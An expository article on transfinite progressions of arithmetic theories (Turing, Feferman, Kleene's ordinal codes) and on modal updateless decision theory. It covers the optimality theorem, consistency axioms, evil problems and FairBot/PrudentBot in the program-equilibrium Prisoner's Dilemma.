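One can add local or uniform reflection at each successor step instead of consistency. RFN^α(T) is the theory after α rounds of uniform reflection.

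Gödel's theorem rules out a mechanical system that proves every truth of arithmetic. Turing hoped to confine the non-mechanical part of the reasoning to judging whether an expression stands for an ordinal.

### Why a machine needs codes for ordinals

The three rules don't yet define theories an agent can use. Con(T_ω) must be a sentence of arithmetic, so it has to contain a formula that picks out the axioms of T_ω. Arithmetic has names for numbers but not for ordinals. The designer therefore needs an ordinal notation, which is a number that encodes instructions for building up to the ordinal.

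The usual system is due to Stephen Kleene and goes by the name O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* gives its rules:

- 0 is a code for the ordinal 0.
- If a is a code for α, then 2^a is a code for α+1.
- If program number e halts on every input, and its outputs for 0, 1, 2, … are codes that each build on the one before, then 3·5^e is a code for the limit of the ordinals they denote.

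The ordinals 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the codes 0, 1, 2, 4 and 16. Each finite ordinal has only one code, but ω has infinitely many. For example, a program that lists the codes for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on gives one code for ω, and a program that lists only the codes for even numbers gives another. Since codes are numbers, most ordinals have none. The ordinals that have codes are the computable ordinals, which include ε₀ and extend far beyond it.

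A single computable rule assigns a theory T_a to every number a. No program can decide in general whether a is a genuine code for an ordinal, so the rule also assigns theories to fake codes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* shows how a fake code can yield an inconsistent theory. Let e be a program whose first output is 2^(3·5^e), the supposed successor of the limit 3·5^e that e is meant to define. The theory at 3·5^e then includes the theory at 2^(3·5^e), which has the consistency of the theory at 3·5^e as an axiom. So the theory at 3·5^e proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

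If T is sound, then T_a is sound for every genuine code a, because a sound theory's consistency statement is true and pooling true axioms yields only true axioms.

### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence φ there is a code a for ω+1 such that T_a, starting from PA, proves φ. A program can compute a from φ. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because no single code works for every such sentence. Each T_a is a consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list, so it leaves some true Π1 sentence unproved.

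The proof is a trick with a self-referring program. Suppose φ says that every number passes a certain test. Let e be a program that does the following on input n:

1. It tests the numbers from 0 to n.
2. If they all pass, it outputs the code for n.
3. If any of them fails, it outputs 2^(3·5^e).

A program can use its own number in this way for the same reason a sentence can refer to itself by the diagonal lemma. Here c is 3·5^e and c′ is 2^c.

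If φ is true, the program outputs the codes for 0, 1, 2 and so on, so c is a code for ω and c′ is a code for ω+1. If φ is false, the program outputs c′ from some input onward. T_c then includes T_c′ and is inconsistent, as in the earlier example of a fake code.

PA can carry out the argument for the false case, so it proves "if φ is false, then T_c is inconsistent". T_c′ contains both PA and Con(T_c), so it proves φ.

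This derivation does not assume that φ is true. Frittaion (2024) points out in *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* that T_c′ proves φ in any case, but c′ is not a genuine code if φ is false. All the information about φ is therefore in the choice of code.

The logician Franzen (2003) explains in *Progressions of theories* that the infinitely many axioms Con(PA), Con(PA+1), Con(PA+2) and so on do not help prove φ either. The same trick works in one step if we describe the axioms of PA in a contrived way, as "the usual axioms, and also 0 = 1 if some number fails the test". When φ is true, this describes exactly the axioms of PA, but the consistency sentence built from this description obviously implies φ. So even "add Con(PA)" is ambiguous until we fix a description of PA. Kleene's system fixes the description at the finite stages, so the trick only becomes possible at ω, where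 a program first enters the code.

Turing was aware of the problem. He wrote that a simpler construction with the same feature used "small ordinals expressed in a very complex and artificial way", whereas he had been thinking of large ordinals expressed simply.

### Iterating consistency, local reflection and uniform reflection

Turing was mainly interested in Π2 sentences, such as "this program halts on every input". He expected, but could not prove, that his hierarchy would reach all the true ones. His hierarchy used a form of local reflection, and Feferman (1962), in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*, showed that local reflection does not reach them all. Iterating either consistency or local reflection over all genuine codes proves exactly the sentences that follow from PA together with the true Π1 sentences.

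Every instance of local reflection for PA follows from PA and some true Π1 sentence, and the same argument extends to later stages. If everything T_b proves follows from PA and true Π1 sentences, then so does every instance of local reflection for T_b. A limit stage is the union of the earlier stages, so by induction everything provable at any stage follows from PA and true Π1 sentences.

True Π1 axioms add no provably total functions, so consistency and local reflection cannot prove Goodstein's theorem however far they are iterated, whatever ordinal codes the designer uses. A single round of uniform Σ1-reflection is enough to prove it.

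Iterated uniform reflection has no such limit. Feferman proved that every true sentence of arithmetic, however many quantifiers it has, is provable in PA with uniform reflection iterated along some genuine code. He gave ω^(ω^(ω+1)) as an upper bound on the ordinals needed.

### How uniform reflection reaches every truth

Feferman's proof is notoriously hard to follow. *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2025) gives a much simpler one, which turns the truth of a sentence into a property of an ordering.

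The idea is easiest to see for a Π2 sentence φ, "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where R is checkable. Let L be the set of pairs (x, k) such that no y below k satisfies R(x, y). Pairs with smaller x come first, and among pairs with the same x, the one with larger k comes first. A computer can decide which pairs belong to L and which of two pairs comes first.

If φ is true, each x contributes a finite block of pairs, and the blocks follow one another to form an ordering of type ω. If φ fails for some x, then (x, 0), (x, 1) and so on all belong to L, and each comes before the previous one in the ordering, so L contains an infinite descending sequence. L is therefore a well-ordering, meaning an ordering with no such sequence, exactly when φ is true. For sentences with more quantifiers, the ordering comes from a tree of attempts to refute the sentence.

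Transfinite induction along L is the principle that if a property holds of each element of L whenever it holds of all earlier elements, then it holds of every element. PA with this principle proves φ, because a counterexample to φ would produce a descending sequence that contradicts the principle.

The remaining step is to derive the induction from reflection. Suppose that for every c before some stage b of L, a theory earlier than the one at b proves induction up to c. The theory at b can then use uniform reflection to go from "for every c, induction up to c is provable" to "for every c, induction up to c holds", which gives induction up to b. Showing that this works at every stage seems to require induction along L, which is what we are trying to prove. Löb's theorem, which also prevents an agent from trusting its own proofs, avoids this circularity. PA only has to prove that the claim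 about all stages holds *if PA proves it*, and by Löb's theorem PA then proves the claim outright.

As in Turing's construction, the iterated theory proves φ whether or not φ is true. If φ is false, L is not a well-ordering, and the theory is unsound.

### How long the iteration must be

Pakhomov and colleagues also found how long the iterations have to be. They allow iteration along any computable ordering that PA can verify to be linear. For every n, each true Π(2n+1) sentence can be proved by iterating along some ordering of type ω^n + 1. For n ≥ 1, orderings of type ω^n or less are not enough to prove even all true Π(2n) sentences. So type ω + 1 suffices for all true Π2 and Π3 sentences, but type ω does not. For Π4 and Π5 sentences, type ω² + 1 suffices, but ω² does not.

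Codes in Kleene's system carry more information than an arbitrary computable ordering. For instance, a computer can tell whether a code has the form of a successor or a limit. This leaves less room to hide a sentence in the code, and the known iterations are longer. An iteration of length ω^(n+1) + 1 suffices to prove any true Π(2n+1) sentence. Every truth of arithmetic therefore has a proof at some ordinal below ω^ω, and no smaller bound works. This bound is far below both Feferman's original bound and ε₀.

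Turing had hoped that the ordinal needed to prove a theorem would measure the theorem's depth. Pakhomov and colleagues think the existence of an upper bound on these ordinals counts against this idea. If rigged codes make every truth of arithmetic provable below ω^ω, the smallest ordinal that yields a proof is not a sensible measure of a sentence's strength.

### The same iterations over intuitionistic arithmetic

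Feferman's theorem depends on the logic of the base theory as well as on the codes. Heyting arithmetic (HA) has the same arithmetical axioms as PA but uses intuitionistic logic, which drops the law that every sentence is either true or false. Frittaion shows that, as with PA, iterating consistency or local reflection over HA proves exactly what follows from HA and the true Π1 sentences.

Iterating uniform reflection over HA gives a weaker result than Feferman's. The iterations prove exactly the sentences provable in HA with the recursive ω-rule, which lets one conclude "for all x, φ(x)" from a program that produces a proof of φ(n) for each number n. Albert Dragalin had stated this theorem with only a sketch of a proof, and Frittaion gives a new, complete proof.

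Every sentence provable in this way has a computational justification. For example, if it says that for every x there is a y with some property, there is a program that finds such a y. Some classical truths have no such justification, so no choice of code makes them provable over HA. One is "every program, run on its own code, either halts or does not halt", since justifying it would take a program that solves the halting problem. The iterations do prove every true sentence that uses neither "or" nor "there is", so each classical truth has a provable counterpart, in which "there is an x" becomes "it is not the case that every x fails".

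### "Go higher" is not yet an instruction

The instruction "reason at stage ω+1" does not determine a theory, because different codes for ω+1 give different theorems. Turing proved that no way of assigning theories to codes can avoid this while the theories keep growing. The completeness theorems therefore don't let a designer get around Gödel by moving the agent to later stages until it can prove what it needs.

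His argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose the theorems depended only on the ordinal, and let B be a sentence that is provable at ω² + 1 but not at ω². Given any Π1 sentence φ, write a program that checks φ for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. As long as they pass, it outputs codes for ω, ω·2, ω·3 and onward. If a number fails, each later output is only one step above the last. The limit of the outputs is ω² if φ is true and some smaller ordinal if φ is false, so B is provable one stage above the limit exactly when φ is true. A computer could then list all the true Π1 sentences by searching for proofs of B using the code built from each φ. It could also list the false ones by finding their counterexamples, and with both lists it could decide whether any program halts, which no computer can do.

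The designer must therefore choose a code and know that it is genuine. Theories at genuine codes are sound, so anyone who knows that a is genuine and that T_a proves φ can conclude that φ is true. Recognising a suitable code is therefore at least as hard as recognising that φ is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about both Turing's and Feferman's theorems.

Recognizing a genuine code is much harder in general. Defining what makes a number a genuine code requires quantifying over all infinite sequences of numbers, or over something equally complex. *Truth and Turing* notes that the completeness proof draws on this complexity. No formula of arithmetic defines the set of genuine codes, and anyone who could decide membership in it could decide the truth of every arithmetical sentence without reflection axioms.

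Picking one code for each computable ordinal and iterating through all of them doesn't help either. Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that some paths of this kind leave some true Π1 sentences unproved, and Franzen stresses that their result doesn't depend on the details of how one defines the theories. Feferman (1998) concluded in *Ordinal logics* that Turing's idea becomes problematic for its intended use without a clear rationale for choosing codes. If an agent's designer chooses a bad code by applying Turing's construction to a false φ, the agent reasons in an inconsistent theory and can prove that any action achieves any goal.

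### Fixing the codes in advance

One safeguard is to use a single transparent system of codes throughout. For ordinals below ε₀, the standard system writes each ordinal in powers of ω, as in the last column of the Goodstein table. A short algorithm determines which of two such expressions is larger. The algorithm contains no hidden test of an unrelated sentence, and "α rounds of reflection" has a definite meaning for every α below ε₀.

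Turing considered fixing one code, preferably for a large ordinal, and using only the ordinals below it. This restores the classification of theorems by depth. But he noted that a single theory then contains everything the hierarchy proves, and that theory is incomplete by Gödel's theorem.

Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev developed a method for measuring the strength of theories using natural codes of this kind. Pakhomov and colleagues explain that when the codes are natural, the number of rounds needed to obtain a theory does reflect its strength. Schmerl's formula converts a few rounds of a stronger reflection principle into many rounds of a weaker one without changing which Πn sentences are provable, for a chosen n. For example, PA proves the same Π1 sentences as the theory obtained by adding ε₀ rounds of consistency to primitive recursive arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA.

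Logicians agree about the standard examples of "natural" systems of codes for ordinals, but they have no accepted definition that separates these from rigged ones. A designer who wants to go beyond ε₀ also needs a larger system of codes and some reason to believe that its ordering has no infinite descending sequence.

### Climbing only on codes already proved genuine

Georg Kreisel proposed in 1960 using the theories themselves to check the codes, so that the ordinals are not supplied from outside. In an autonomous progression, one may move up to T_a only if an already accepted theory has proved that a is a genuine code for an ordinal.

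This makes Turing's trick useless. To show that c is genuine, an accepted theory would have to prove that the outputs of program e keep increasing, which they do only if φ is true. The theory would then already prove φ without moving up to T_c′.

Arithmetic can't define the set of genuine codes, so the theories need a formula that serves as a certificate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the formula must be chosen so that if a correct theory proves it for a number a, then a is a genuine code. Some genuine codes may never receive a certificate.

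Kreisel singled out two progressions of this kind. One was meant to capture finitism, which restricts mathematics to reasoning about finite objects, and he showed that the ordinals it reaches have ε₀ as their least upper bound. The other was meant to capture predicativism, which accepts the natural numbers but allows a set to be defined only in terms of sets already available. The theories in this second progression sort sets into levels, and a set's definition may refer only to sets of lower levels. Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently showed in 1964 that the limit of this progression is the ordinal Γ₀.

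The definition of Γ₀ uses a family of functions that Oswald Veblen introduced in 1908. Let V_0(β) be ω^β. The function V_1 lists in order the fixed points of V_0, which are the ordinals β for which ω^β = β. The first of these, V_1(0), is ε₀. V_2 lists the fixed points of V_1, and so on. At a limit λ, V_λ lists the ordinals that are values of every earlier function. Γ₀ is the smallest ordinal above 0 such that V_α(β) is less than Γ₀ whenever α and β are.

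Schütte had calculated the proof-theoretic ordinal of each theory in the predicative progression. At level ω^α it is V_α(0), which means roughly that the theory can certify codes for ordinals below V_α(0) but no further. Since ω^ε₀ = ε₀, the theory at level ε₀ certifies codes for the ordinals below V_ε₀(0), which is much larger than ε₀. The theories at those new levels certify codes for still larger ordinals. Repeating this gives access to every level below Γ₀, but not to Γ₀ itself, because a theory at a level below Γ₀ certifies only codes for ordinals below Γ₀.

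A logician can write down a code for Γ₀ and prove that it is genuine, using principles that none of the theories in the progression contain. A designer could give an agent the theory at that code, but would then be relying on those principles. If the designer keeps to the rule instead, a computer can list everything the progression proves, so by Gödel's theorem there is a true Π1 sentence that no stage proves.

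## Decision problems that a stronger consistency axiom solves

No stage of these hierarchies proves every truth of arithmetic, but an agent making a particular decision only needs to prove enough about the consequences of its actions. For a large class of problems, PA+n is strong enough for some finite n, and the designer can determine a sufficient n from the problem's definition.

### Agents and problems as formulas

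The agent with the lamp had one possible action and one goal. Vladimir Slepnev proposed modal UDT, which extends the idea to any finite number of actions and outcomes. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, a family of proposals in which an agent asks what would follow if its own decision algorithm produced a given output. Soares and Fallenstein credit this insight to Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who arrived at it independently. Modal UDT is a version simple enough to write as formulas of GL.

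Number the outcomes from best to worst, and the actions in any fixed order. Let A_i be the sentence "the agent takes action i" and U_j the sentence "outcome j occurs". The agent then does the following:

1. For outcome 1, it goes through the actions in order and checks whether A_i → U_1 has a proof. It takes the first action for which it finds one.
2. If it finds none, it repeats this for outcome 2, then outcome 3, and so on down to the worst.
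3. If no sentence of this form has a proof, it takes action 1 by default.

The agent can also search the proofs of a stronger theory. PA+φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ, so GL can express "PA+φ proves ψ" as □(φ → ψ). GL can therefore describe agents that reason in extensions of PA, even though its box refers only to PA, as long as φ is a formula of GL. The consistency axioms are such formulas, since PA+n is PA plus the single axiom ¬□^n⊥, where □^n⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front.

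Three definitions make it possible to prove theorems about such agents:

- A **modal agent** is a list of letterless formulas, one for each action, such that GL proves that exactly one of them is true.
- A **modal decision problem** is a list of formulas P_1(a), …, P_n(a), one for each outcome. The letters a = (a_1, …, a_m) stand for the actions, and GL again proves that exactly one formula in the list is true.
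- A **modal decision theory** is a list of formulas T_1(u), …, T_m(u), one for each action. The letters u stand for the outcomes, and every letter must be inside a box.

The last condition reflects a difference between an agent and the universe that contains it. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains that the universe can run the agent's program to determine its action, but the agent cannot run the universe, so it has to reason about the universe abstractly, by looking for proofs.

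Putting a decision theory into a decision problem gives a circular definition, since the action depends on what PA proves about the outcome and the outcome depends on the action. Barasz and colleagues use two theorems about GL to show that the equations defining the action and outcome always have a solution, and that PA proves any two solutions equivalent. Both results hold because the action at a given rank depends only on boxed formulas, and these depend only on lower ranks, so one can fill in the rank table from the lowest rank up.

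A decision problem is **provably extensional** if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where a ↔ b means that the two lists agree item by item. In words, any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, however they arrived at the action. If the letters for the actions never occur inside a box, the condition is a propositional tautology and GL proves it immediately. In other cases a computer can check it, since GL is decidable. A theorem in *Some observations on the FGH theorem* (2021) limits how far the check has to go: a formula that GL doesn't prove already fails in a model whose depth is bounded by a measure of the formula's complexity.

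The following problem fails the condition. An agent gets a prize exactly when PA *proves* that it presses a button. One agent always presses, and another presses if and only if PA is consistent. Both press, but PA can prove this only about the first, so only the first gets the prize. The outcome depends on a prediction as well as on the action, and the results below do not cover such problems.

### An agent that lacks Con(PA)

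Suppose action 1 leads to a good outcome if PA is consistent and a bad one otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. The problem is provably extensional, and action 1 is the right choice. The agent looks for proofs of "1 leads to good", "2 leads to good", "1 leads to bad", and "2 leads to bad", in that order. The table compares an agent that searches for proofs in PA with one that searches for proofs in PA+1.

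| Rank | Good action | PA agent takes | Because of the sentence | Outcome | PA+1 agent takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 leads to good | bad | 1 | bad |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 leads to good | bad | 1 | good |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 leads to bad | good | 1 | good |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 leads to bad | bad | 1 | good |
| 4 and above | 1 | 2 | 2 leads to bad | bad | 1 | good |

At rank 0 every box is true, so the PA agent acts on the first sentence and takes action 1. The outcome is bad, which makes "1 leads to good" false at rank 0 and unprovable at every later rank. At rank 1 the agent acts on "2 leads to good", which holds at rank 0 only because the agent doesn't take action 2 there. It takes action 2, the outcome is bad, and that sentence also becomes unprovable. At rank 2 it acts on "1 leads to bad" and gets the good outcome, which refutes that sentence. At rank 3 only "2 leads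 to bad" is left. The agent takes action 2 and the outcome is bad, which agrees with the sentence, so nothing changes at later ranks.

The values that count are the settled ones, so the real PA agent takes action 2 and gets the bad outcome.

The agent would fall back on its default if it could prove nothing about either action, but PA proves "2 leads to bad". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and the agent would take action 1. So if the agent takes action 2, PA must be consistent, and in that case action 2 is bad. PA can carry out this argument. It has no similar argument about action 1, which the agent takes at rank 0 with a bad outcome and at rank 2 with a good one. The agent therefore chooses action 2, because the only proof it can find is that action 2 leads to the worst outcome.

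Changing the order of the actions would make a difference, though changing the default action would not. If the agent considered action 2 before action 1, it would take action 2 at ranks 0 and 1 and action 1 from rank 2 on, and would get the good outcome. In that order, "1 leads to good" still holds because the agent doesn't take action 1 at rank 0. Whether the PA agent succeeds therefore depends on how the designer happened to number the actions.

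The PA+1 agent succeeds with either numbering. Provability in PA+1 ignores rank 0, so in the order used in the table, the bad outcome at rank 0 no longer counts against "1 leads to good". The agent takes action 1 at rank 1, gets a good outcome, and has no reason to change its action.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a variant in which action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, while action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. In the rank table, this agent takes action 1 only at rank 0, where the payoff is 0, so it gets 5. PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", but only because the agent doesn't take action 1. An agent that took action 1 unconditionally would get 10. With Con(PA) as an axiom, the original agent takes action 1 and gets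 10.

### The optimality theorem

Benja Fallenstein proved that adding the right true axiom always fixes a failure of this kind. For every provably extensional decision problem, there is a true letterless formula φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any modal agent when UDT searches for proofs in PA+φ. The proof has five steps.

1. For each action i, take the agent that always chooses i, and let f(i) be the outcome it gets.
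2. Every agent in fact takes some action i. Since the outcome depends only on the action, it gets f(i). So no agent can do better than the best of the outcomes f(1), …, f(m). Let k be the first action that leads to this best outcome.
3. Let φ be the conjunction of the sentences "the agent that always chooses i gets outcome f(i)", for every action i. This is a letterless formula, and it is true.
4. PA+φ proves "if modal UDT takes action k, it gets the best outcome". For suppose it takes action k. Then it does the same as the agent that always chooses k, so by extensionality it gets the same outcome, and φ states which outcome that is.
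5. The search therefore stops at the sentence from step 4, if it hasn't stopped already. Suppose it stops earlier, at "action i leads to outcome j". The search runs from best to worst, so j is at least as good as the outcome in step 4. The agent takes action i, and PA+φ is sound, so the agent really does get j. By step 2 no agent can do better than the best outcome, so j is that outcome.

Step 4 requires the problem to be *provably* extensional, because the comparison with the constant agent has to be carried out inside PA+φ. Step 5 requires φ to be true, because with a false axiom the agent might find a proof that an action leads to a wonderful outcome when it doesn't.

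Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran had earlier proved a version of the theorem for agents that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. In some versions of UDT, the agent "plays chicken with the universe". Before it considers outcomes, it looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and takes that action if it finds one. According to a comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein verified that the theorem should hold for this kind of agent too.

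The theorem is less useful on its own than it seems, because the axiom φ lists what every action leads to. A designer who knew all that could pick the best action without the agent's search.

Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, which *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves. For any rival decision theory T, if φ is true and PA+φ proves which action T takes in the problem and which outcome it gets, then modal UDT with φ does at least as well as T. The proof resembles steps 4 and 5. By extensionality, if modal UDT takes T's action, it gets T's outcome, and PA+φ can prove this. The search will therefore stop there unless it has already found something at least as good.

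In this version, the axiom only has to determine how well one rival performs, rather than cover every action. The agent can then do at least as well as that rival. But the designer would still need a different axiom for each problem and each rival.

### Consistency axioms are enough

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff noticed that the designer can do without these special axioms. A strong enough consistency axiom always works.

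The rank table shows why. The formula □⊥ is true only at rank 0, □□⊥ only at ranks 0 and 1, and in general □^n⊥ only at the first n ranks, so adding ¬□^n⊥ to PA deletes the first n rows. The truth value of every letterless formula stops changing at some rank. If it is constant from rank n onward, it is the same in every remaining row, so PA+n proves either the formula or its negation. Since PA+n is sound, it proves whichever is true.

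The axiom φ in the optimality theorem and the formulas for what a rival theory does are letterless, and PA+n proves them all once n is large enough. The designer only has to trust that PA+n is sound, and doesn't have to know which action is best or what any action leads to. One such axiom also works for many problems, including ones the designer never thought of.

A comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* described the fact about letterless formulas as an unpublished folk theorem, but a later comment pointed out that it was already in George Boolos's work. In 1976, Boolos's *On deciding the truth of certain statements involving the notion of consistency* took up Harvey Friedman's question about the truth of sentences built up from "PA is consistent" using "not", "and", and "PA together with X is consistent", where X is any sentence already built this way. These sentences are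 letterless formulas in a different notation.

### Finding a sufficient n

The easiest way to find a sufficient n is to count how deeply the boxes in the problem are nested, ignoring connectives. A formula with nesting depth d settles by rank d. A formula with no boxes has the same value at every rank. If ψ settles by rank d − 1, then □ψ settles by rank d. At any rank from d upward, □ψ is true if ψ is true at all lower ranks. Those include ranks 0 to d − 1, and any others repeat the value at d − 1.

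To apply this to a decision problem, we replace the letter for one action with "true" and the letters for the others with "false". Doing this for each action gives a letterless formula for its outcome, and the greatest nesting depth of boxes in these formulas is a sufficient n. In the example with two actions, the only box is in □⊥, so PA+1 is enough. If the lamp from earlier has a safety device that searches the proofs of PA+k for a contradiction, the problem contains □^(k+1)⊥, and an agent that searches the proofs of PA+(k+1) will press the button.

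Nesting depth can overstate what the agent needs. The formula □¬□⊥ has depth 2, but it is equivalent to □⊥, which has depth 1. A more careful method is to put the formula into normal form, as a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (Čačić and Kovač, 2013) notes that this combination can be simplified further because each of these formulas implies the next. The largest number of boxes in any remaining formula gives a sufficient n.

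Any larger n also works, since PA+n gets stronger as n grows and stays sound. But below the sufficient n, a stronger theory can do worse than a weaker one. In one example, action 2 is good if PA is inconsistent, or if PA+2 is consistent and PA+3 is not, and action 1 is good otherwise. In the rank table, action 2 is therefore good at ranks 0 and 3, and action 1 is good at every other rank.

| Rank | Good action | PA agent takes | PA+1 agent takes |
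|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 (bad) | 1 (bad) |
| 1 | 1 | 2 (bad) | 1 (good) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 (good) | 1 (good) |
| 3 | 2 | 2 (good) | 1 (bad) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 (good) | 2 (bad) |
| 5 and above | 1 | 1 (good) | 2 (bad) |

By rank 4 the PA agent has run out of provable sentences, so it takes action 1 by default, which happens to be right. The PA+1 agent still has "2 leads to bad" at rank 5, and this sentence keeps it on action 2 forever. Agents that search PA+2 and PA+3 also end up with action 2. The boxes in this problem have nesting depth 4, and from PA+4 on every agent chooses action 1 for a good reason. So adding one or two consistency axioms without checking the problem's nesting depth isn't guaranteed to improve an agent's decisions.

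### Computing what an agent does

A computer can produce all these tables one row at a time. It can stop as soon as no box changes from one row to the next, because the actions and outcomes in those two rows are then also the same, so no later row can differ. Since each box changes at most once, a problem with k different boxes needs at most k + 2 rows. In the first example, the boxes have the same values at ranks 3 and 4, so that table can end there. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* also uses the fact that each box changes at most once, to show that a modal agent's behaviour eventually stops changing no matter what the other player does at each rank.

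Barasz and colleagues checked the results in their paper with a program that two of them had written. Fallenstein and Soares later added modal UDT to this program, which computes the agent's action from a decision problem and the number of consistency axioms. Almost immediately, its answer for a problem with a predictor contradicted a proof that the researchers had worked out on a whiteboard. They rechecked the proof and found a mistake.

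### Problems that defeat a given agent

The optimality theorem gives an n that works for a given problem, but no single n works for every problem. Replacing "PA is consistent" with "PA+n is consistent" in the first example produces a problem in which an agent that searches PA+n fails, just as the PA agent failed in the original, while an agent that searches PA+(n+1) succeeds.

One might hope that a cleverer design than modal UDT would avoid this. A construction by a LessWrong user called drnickbone, which Fallenstein translated into provability logic, rules that out for all modal decision theories. For any such theory T with at least two actions, there is an "evil" problem that works as follows:

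- The problem contains a computation of what T does in this same problem.
- An agent that takes the same action as T gets the second-best outcome.
- An agent that takes any other action gets the best outcome.

The first item is circular, but the theorem about solutions to such equations resolves the circularity and gives a list of letterless formulas, B, for T's action. The problem compares the actual agent's action with B. It uses the agent's action only outside boxes, so it is provably extensional. T matches B and gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes some other action gets the best one.

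For modal UDT with PA and two actions, one can work out the evil problem by hand. The agent gets the bad outcome at every rank because the good action is always the one it doesn't take. It takes action 1 at rank 0 and action 2 at rank 1. From rank 2 on, it takes action 1 because of the sentence "1 leads to bad". The table also shows what an agent that searches PA+1 does on the same problem.

| Rank | PA agent takes | Good action | PA+1 agent takes | Its outcome |
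|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | bad |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | good |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | bad |
| 3 and above | 1 | 2 | 2 | good |

The PA+1 agent gets the good outcome here, but it has an evil problem of its own, which the PA+2 agent solves, and so on. **For every provably extensional problem there is an n that works, but there is no n that works for every provably extensional problem.**

The designer can avoid the whole sequence by adding all the consistency axioms at once. PA+ω proves ¬□^n⊥ for every n, so it decides every letterless formula. By the same five steps, an agent that searches PA+ω gets the best outcome in every provably extensional problem that GL can express. Adding the single axiom of 1-consistency would also be enough, since Boolos notes that it decides every sentence built from 0 = 1, the connectives and the formula for provability.

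This is compatible with the existence of evil problems because an agent that searches PA+ω is no longer a modal decision theory. Barasz and colleagues give the consistency of PA+ω as an example of a sentence that no PA+n decides. Each letterless formula is decided by some PA+n, so no letterless formula can express that sentence, and GL with a box for PA cannot describe the new agent's search. In a richer language with a symbol for provability in PA+ω, the evil problem for this agent can be built as before.

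How much these problems count against an agent is open to dispute. Christiano argued that they rest on a computational trick. To win, the rival has to work out what the first agent does and then do something else. This requires it to think for longer, so it is no surprise that it does better. If the first agent learned what the rival decides, it could do equally well. The strengthened theorem makes this last point precise for modal UDT.

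The rank tables partly support Christiano. In the evil problem for the PA agent, that agent's action settles at rank 2 and the PA+1 agent's at rank 3. But an agent that takes action 2 without any reasoning also wins. Whoever selected that agent for this problem did the extra thinking, so Christiano's argument holds only if we count the designer's reasoning as well as the agent's.

Another defence is that comparing T with other agents is unfair. The evil problem for T contains a fixed copy of T, which stays the same when a different agent replaces T. But if T itself had chosen differently, the copy would have too, and T would still have received the second-best outcome. On this view T made no mistake, because it could not have won by choosing differently.

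Randomising doesn't remove the difficulty. With N options, a variant of the evil problem rewards the option that T is least likely to choose. T chooses that option, and so wins, with probability at most 1/N, while an agent that always chooses it wins every time.

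## Predictors and other agents: where extra strength helps, fails or costs

The optimality theorem covers problems in which the agent affects the outcome only through its action. This condition often fails when other agents are involved. If a second program reads the agent's source code and tries to prove what the agent will do, the outcome also depends on whether such a proof exists. Adding consistency axioms can still help in these cases, but in some problems no number of them is enough, and sometimes an agent with stronger axioms gets a lower payoff.

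### FairBot and PrudentBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so in standard game theory both defect.

The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program can then cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. Two copies cooperate, but adding a comment to the code of one of them is enough to make both defect. Barasz and colleagues looked for players that cooperate more flexibly. Four of their players matter here:

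- **CooperateBot** always cooperates.
- **DefectBot** always defects.
- **FairBot** cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects.
- **PrudentBot** cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Otherwise it defects.

If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a player that defects against it. Vladimir Slepnev found that two FairBots cooperate with each other, which may be surprising because each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. Let A and B be the sentences "the first FairBot cooperates" and "the second FairBot cooperates". By definition, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. It therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B". This holds even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages.

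FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real fault, because many things that can't predict anyone fit the description of a CooperateBot. Their example is a cold virus, which "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse, though nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting friends.

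A player cannot correct this fault by looking only at how the opponent treats it. If PA proves that the player cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the player, so proofs about the opponent's move do not distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. PrudentBot therefore also checks that the opponent defects against a third player, DefectBot, and CooperateBot fails this test because it cooperates with every player.

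### Why the second check needs PA+1

FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA can't prove it. FairBot would cooperate if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, and PA proves this false sentence only if PA is inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to Con(PA). Oesterheld (2022) explains in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that players of this kind would cooperate with everyone if PA were inconsistent, because their searches would always succeed. Proving that they ever defect requires assuming that PA is consistent.

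Suppose a designer uses PA for both of PrudentBot's checks. This version cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □⊥ is true, as FairBot does. Let p be the sentence "this version cooperates with its own copy". Then

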